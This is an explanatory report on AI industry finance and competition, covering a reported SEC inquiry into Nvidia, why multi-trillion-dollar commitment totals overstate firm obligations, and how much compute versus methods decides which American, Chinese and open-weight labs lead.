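In November 2026 three news organisations reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, was investigating Nvidia (summarised in Dina, 2026, *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*). The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 November that the civil investigation covered whether Nvidia's disclosures had misled investors. Three days later, Reuters cited two people who said that enforcement staff were looking at possible accounting issues. The New York Times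 confirmed the investigation through its own sources, one of whom said it was at an early stage.

Three separate reports make it very likely that the inquiry exists, but Reuters and the Times could not identify the accounting issues. In Dina's summaries, none of the three reports connects the inquiry to vendor financing.

The only accounting change that both Reuters and the Times mention is in how Nvidia reports revenue by country. In 2025 it began to use the location of a customer's headquarters instead of the billing address, and Singapore disappeared from the list. American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, over suspected shipments of restricted chips to China. But Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* notes that it is unclear whether the SEC's inquiry is about this change. The SEC may end the inquiry without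 bringing charges. Nvidia's shares fell 14% on the day of the Reuters report, which suggests that investors were nervous but is not evidence of wrongdoing.

### Why the totals overstate firm obligations

A contract sets out who has to pay, when, and under what conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the customer will have the money, and it may not include everything the two sides have agreed. In 2004 the SEC charged Lucent with wrongly reporting about $1.1 billion of revenue in 2000, partly because its staff had made side promises to customers. Elon Musk claimed in November that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract" (quoted by Tangermann), though he gave no evidence and Nvidia has disclosed $390 billion of supply commitments.

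The largest headline total is Bloomberg's October 2026 count of more than $3 trillion in future commitments at Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Stanciuc reports that this consists of $1.3 trillion of leases that have not yet started and $1.9 trillion of other orders. For several reasons, the total overstates what these companies must soon spend on AI.

The total includes money for things unrelated to data centres, such as parts for Meta's consumer devices and the rights to films and other content at Alphabet and Amazon.

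Some of the money owed on leases is due decades from now, since the longest leases run for 30 years. A lease of $1 billion a year for 30 years adds $30 billion to the total, but at an interest rate of 6% those payments are worth about $13.8 billion today.

Adding up different companies' commitments can count the same machines twice. Anthropic has promised Google at least $121.3 billion for cloud computing, and Google has ordered chips to provide it. The Wall Street Journal's August count of about $3 trillion covered nine companies, including Nvidia, so it contained both Nvidia's orders for parts and other companies' orders for the chips Nvidia will make from them.

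Customers may also not have to pay for capacity that suppliers fail to deliver. Parekh reports that developers or local authorities delayed, withdrew or blocked at least 47 large American data-centre projects in 2026, and that Bernstein considers only about 35% of the planned pipeline credible. Anthropic can abandon a $45 billion contract with Nscale under conditions tied to a site in West Virginia. Roughly a quarter of Anthropic's own total of about $900 billion is terminable or conditional.

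Announcements that use the words "up to" are the least reliable. Nvidia's announced $100 billion for OpenAI fell to $30 billion within months, and its $250 billion guarantee fell to $105 billion within weeks.

The totals are too low in one respect. Bloomberg's count leaves out existing debts and leases that have already started, and companies usually record nothing for guarantees they don't expect to pay. Meta's figure for Hyperion, for example, counts only the $12.3 billion of rent for the first four years. If Meta left then and nobody else wanted the site, the guarantee could require it to cover much of what the bondholders had lent.

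## Comparisons between labs: how far compute decides who leads

Investors are financing these chips on the assumption that labs with more compute will have better models. The evidence fit this assumption well at the end of 2025, when OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both the most compute and the highest-scoring models. But by mid-2026 Anthropic had the highest score, even though it had ranked third in compute and owned hardly any chips.

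### Compute and scores at each lab

Epoch AI estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five American labs use for research, training and serving customers. The table gives these estimates in millions of H100-equivalents, along with each lab's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point represents a little less than a month of progress.

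| Lab | Compute, end of 2024 | Compute, end of 2025 (90% range) | Best score, end of 2025 | Best known score, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 (1.25 to 2.19) | 154.2 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 159.4 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 (1.01 to 2.55) | 153.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 156.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 (0.84 to 1.72) | 149.9 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 160 (Claude Fable 5) |
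| Meta | 0.25 | 1.00 (0.61 to 1.64) | | 155.1 (Muse Spark) |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 (0.59 to 0.79) | 147.4 (Grok 4) | |
| DeepSeek | | | 146.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | |
| Moonshot AI | | | 145.6 (Kimi K2 Thinking) | 155.5 (Kimi K3) |

The scores for Fable 5 and Kimi K3 come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), and the Kimi K3 score is preliminary. Gaps of two or three points mean little. The 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, runs from 156 to 167, so Anthropic's lead over OpenAI could be measurement error.

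The estimate of OpenAI's compute is the firmest because the company disclosed its power capacity, which grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's cloud bills and got 1.64 million H100-equivalents, 6% less than the estimate based on power capacity.

The estimate for Google DeepMind involves much more guesswork. Google owned chips equivalent to about 5 million H100s, of which Epoch AI assumes 3.4 million were running. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the half of this running capacity that serves Google's cloud business and 57% of the other half. That comes to 46% of the running capacity, or the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s. Meta's figure is similarly uncertain because nobody outside the company knows how many of its chips it uses to choose posts and advertisements.

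xAI shows why one famous cluster is a poor measure of a lab. It opened the first widely known cluster of 100,000 GPUs in September 2024, but at the end of that year it had only about half as much compute as OpenAI.

Chinese labs have far less compute than the leading US labs. Zhipu's prospectus reports spending $216 million on research compute over a year, enough to rent about 12,000 H100s around the clock at $2 an hour. MiniMax's $141 million would cover about 8,000. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

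### A study of 809 models

A handful of labs can't show how much of a model's quality comes from compute and how much from skill. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used a much larger sample of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted this equation to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

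Here y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, after a correction for guessing. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the left-hand side, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The period effect captures methods that spread to everyone, and the developer effect captures each developer's "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising ten to the power of the result converts the effect into a multiple of compute. The period effect for the last part of the sample is 0.69, so shared progress was equivalent to using about 7.5 times as much compute.

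Across all 809 models, differences in compute explain 32% of the variation in scores and developer effects explain 14%, while almost half is unexplained. Microsoft got 60 times as much from its compute as a typical small developer. DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much as a typical small developer, an advantage that could be due to chance. Even within one company, and after allowing for release dates, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom.

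Compute matters more among the best models. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30% to 85%, an increase of 2.5 on the equation's scale. More compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's own methods 0.3, while factors specific to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3. Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

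That conclusion depends heavily on one bad estimate, the study's figure of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5's training compute, which is based on a website's guess. The figure is 20 times the 2 × 10²⁶ that OpenAI's description of the project suggests and about 60 times Epoch AI's estimate from test scores. With 2 × 10²⁶, more compute would contribute 0.79 × 2.4 ≈ 1.9 of the 2.5, or about three-quarters. With Epoch AI's estimate, the share would be 60%.

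The slope is also uncertain. For the larger models of the major developers it is only 0.47, which would reduce compute's contribution to less than half. Random errors in the compute figures may explain part of the difference, because they flatten an estimated slope. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's guesses and still found that compute was the main cause of progress at the top. The direction of the result is therefore credible, but the estimate of 80% to 90% is probably too high.

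The sample also leaves out reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten they had excluded, compute mattered somewhat less.

### Why compute and skill are hard to separate

The study counts only the compute used to train each model. If a lab discovers a better method by running thousands of experiments, the study's equation counts the benefit as the developer's skill rather than as an effect of compute. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so the study can leave out far more compute than it counts.

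Small models also often depend on large ones. The study's example of rising efficiency is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which slightly outscored a 2023 Google model using a fiftieth of the compute. That compute figure implies only about 100 billion training tokens, because Nvidia made the model by cutting down a finished 15-billion-parameter model and retraining it. The figure leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Microsoft also appears efficient at least partly because its small Phi models were trained on text generated by larger models.

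A lab's success can also increase its compute, because a good model attracts customers and investors, whose money the lab can spend on chips. Anthropic's compute grew almost sixfold in 2025 while its revenue was rising fast, so a comparison at the end of the year can't show how much the chips contributed to its success.

Some compute estimates are circular evidence that compute predicts test scores. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its scores, so the two are sure to correlate.

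### How fast methods improve and who benefits

Better methods help labs with few chips to catch up. Most estimates put the rate of improvement near threefold a year, with wide ranges:

| Measure | Improvement per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for a fixed level of pretraining performance, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score, apart from hardware | 3.2 times (1.5 to 6.8) | *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* |
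| Algorithmic efficiency, from a 2024 study | 2 to 6 times | *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| Shared progress in the 809-model study | About 3.5 times | Mertens and colleagues |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects the first two, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the third. The last is the 7.5-fold gain spread over the roughly 20 months between the midpoints of the study's first and last periods. Nearly all of that gain had appeared by the middle period, which is a reason not to treat progress as steady. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models of similar compute and found annual gains that differed by a factor of 16.

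These averages may also exaggerate what a small lab gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested the main innovations of the past decade in small training runs and found a total gain of about eightfold, whereas the usual estimate for large models is 22,000-fold. The biggest improvements, such as the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, bring larger gains in larger training runs. Every lab can use the transformer because it is public, but a lab with more chips gains more from it.

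### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Most of the best ones are Chinese, so researchers often compare open-weight models with closed ones to measure how closely labs with fewer chips follow the leaders.

Every model to top the capabilities index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the gap for open-weight models at four months, slightly wider than in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills.

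The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on nine benchmarks and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of two months.

The choice of tests explains most of the difference. On a set of mathematics competition problems, DeepSeek V4 scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a software test that CAISI had built and never published, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, but this is harder with a private one. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. CAISI had also committed to its tests before seeing the results, so its estimate of eight months is the best single one for DeepSeek V4.

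By scaling01's calculation, Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, matched the level American labs had reached four to five months earlier. On another popular index, weighted towards coding and tasks for agents, the gap was about a month and a half. But the British and American testing institutes found that it performed well below the newest models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

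The gap in months can also be measured in two ways: backwards, as the time since the leader was at the follower's current level, or forwards, as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3's forward gap is about nine to eleven months, because American labs had just made a large jump. In Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models, the average backward gap was four months, but the gap on the index was eight points, which would take about seven months to gain at the usual rate.

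The gap between US and Chinese models looks much smaller in percentages, because scores bunch together near the top of an easy test. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) reports a 2.7% gap, citing Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3%.

### Whether only a few firms can stay at the frontier

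Economists who expect the AI industry to become concentrated argue that only a few companies can keep paying for ever larger training runs. xAI and Meta are good tests of this argument because both could afford such runs.

xAI's chips brought it to the frontier quickly but didn't give it a lasting lead. Grok 4, which had the largest known training run when it came out in July 2025, scored about the same as OpenAI's three-month-old o3. GPT-5 overtook it within a month with perhaps an eighth of the compute, though Epoch AI labels that figure speculative. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet a week after xAI's earlier model, Grok 3. Claude scored three points higher than Grok 3 with less than a tenth of the compute, although it had the advantage of reasoning before it answered.

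Meta finished a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train frontier models on it. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's AI lab had slightly more compute than Anthropic at the time. Llama 4, released the following April, was still a disappointment. A special version ranked near the top of a popular site where users compare chatbots' answers, but the version Meta released ranked far lower. Meta trained the largest model in the family, Behemoth, on only 32,000 H100s and never released it. Behemoth's estimated training compute was about 15 times that of DeepSeek-V3.

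Owning the chips gave Meta a second chance. It hired aggressively, spent $15 billion on a deal to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI, and roughly quadrupled its lab's compute during 2025. In April 2026 its new model, Muse Spark, scored almost the same as a two-month-old Claude model. A company without Meta's profits would probably not have survived a failure as large as Meta's earlier one.

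The concentration argument therefore explains which labs can reach the top of the index better than it explains how those labs rank against each other. No lab has reached the very top without compute on the scale of the American labs, but among labs with that much compute, the one with more chips often ranks lower.

### Whether followers can stay close cheaply

DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored within a point of Grok 4 after training with less than 1% as much compute. This seems to show that labs can catch up with far less compute, though Grok 4 was unusually inefficient and had come out five months earlier.

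A rough calculation shows what lag to expect from compute alone. Suppose that every lab's training compute grows fivefold a year, the trend given in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and that better methods spread at once and make compute three times as effective each year. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 15 a year. The lag in years for a lab with a fixed fraction of the leader's compute is:

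- with a tenth: ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85, or about 10 months
- with a hundredth: ln 100 / ln 15 ≈ 1.7, or about 20 months

Chinese labs probably have a tenth of the leaders' compute or less, but their measured lags of four to eight months are shorter than that gap alone would suggest. They must be making up the difference with more efficient methods or with something they get from the leaders.

One possible source is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing with Claude. scaling01 notes that Chinese scores began rising faster than American ones between August and October 2025. This would fit growing use of distillation, but scaling01 considers it weak evidence. Followers also know which ideas worked, and part of their apparent progress may come from training for public tests.

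Kimi K3 is the strongest evidence that a lab can pursue the leaders cheaply. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that SemiAnalysis had called Chinese labs "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" days before Moonshot, a company of about 300 people, released the model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) accepted in SemiAnalysis's *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

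A good model also needs chips after its release. Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity and stopped taking new subscribers while it added more, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it isn't an example of doing more with a small model.

Supply figures support the DeepSeek chief executive's complaint about the ban on advanced chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mostly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for domestic ones is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026)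 warned in late November that the lag could grow to nine months, partly because American companies were cracking down on distillation.

The trailing labs have stayed close to the leaders for three years, longer than compute alone would predict. But they depend on having leaders to follow, and the methods that keep them close have not yet moved any of them into the lead.

### Whether access matters more than ownership

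Anthropic's record is the best evidence that a lab doesn't need to own its chips. Its compute at the end of 2025 included about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at one site in Indiana, along with Google's TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. Forlini reports that Anthropic had spent years building software that assigns work to different makes of chip. This let it rent whatever was available.

xAI was the opposite case. Before SpaceX bought it, it was the only large independent lab that owned most of its compute, according to Epoch AI. SpaceX's deals with Anthropic, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, began in May 2026 with all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone is equivalent to about 280,000 H100s and added nearly a quarter to what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

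SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google for $920 million a month from October, and a smaller number to the start-up Reflection AI for $150 million a month. With the $1.25 billion a month in Anthropic's original agreement, that comes to about $28 billion a year. SpaceX evidently expected to earn more by renting out these chips than by using them for Grok, at least for now.

SpaceX was still pursuing its own models. Epoch AI estimates that its lab still had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, before subtracting Google's share, and Colossus 2 was still growing.

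Google's deal is more surprising, because Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. That still wasn't enough to supply both its own products and its cloud customers, including Anthropic. So a company can own many chips and still have too few available for its lab.

Labs that rent compute face short-term prices that owners avoid, and these prices pushed Anthropic into a loss in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could "prioritize their own compute needs". They are also its investors and customers, so Anthropic can't easily leave them. It is trying to reduce this dependence through its Anthropic Direct programme.

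So far, access to compute has mattered more than ownership in deciding which labs lead, but only for labs that could sign contracts worth tens of billions of dollars. Moonshot and DeepSeek can't reach the frontier by renting compute the same way while American rules limit what they can buy.

### Smaller companies, universities and governments

Most of the world's AI compute is outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Adding DeepMind and Meta brings the total to about 6 million, out of roughly 20 million worldwide. Smaller companies can rent some of the rest, so their main obstacle is money.

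Many of them could afford the final training run for a good follower model. Epoch AI puts Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came out in January 2026 and scored 148, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, that takes 4.6 million H100-hours, which cost about $9 million at $2 an hour. Research and failed attempts would add to this. If total research compute were four to eight times the cost of the final run, as at MiniMax and Zhipu, the bill would be about $40 million to $75 million before salaries.

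New companies are still trying to enter. Tunguz (2026) lists a 975-billion-parameter open-weight model that the start-up Thinking Machines released in July. But Reflection's contract with SpaceX costs $1.8 billion a year, which suggests how much even a small company must spend to compete seriously at the frontier.

Companies that only want to use AI have much better prospects. Tunguz calculates that the median leading open-weight model cost about 15% less to use than GPT-5.2, and the cheapest about 90% less. Savings depend on the task. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more than a similarly capable small OpenAI model.

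Universities can train useful models, as the Swiss institutions behind Apertus did with about $12 million worth of chip time. They can also study and adapt companies' open-weight models. They are at a greater disadvantage in research on training methods, because improvements that matter at 10²⁶ FLOP may hardly show in the small experiments they can afford.

Governments have more money but haven't spent it on this scale. El Capitan, the fastest known public machine in early 2025, had roughly the speed of 44,000 H100s, or less than 3% of what OpenAI used at the end of that year. Renting a million H100s at $2 an hour would cost $17.5 billion a year. A large national budget could cover that, which is about 6% of the $285.9 billion that Caixin Global reports for American private investment in AI. A government would also need researchers who could use the chips well. Meta lacked them in early 2025,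 though it had far more than $17.5 billion to spend.
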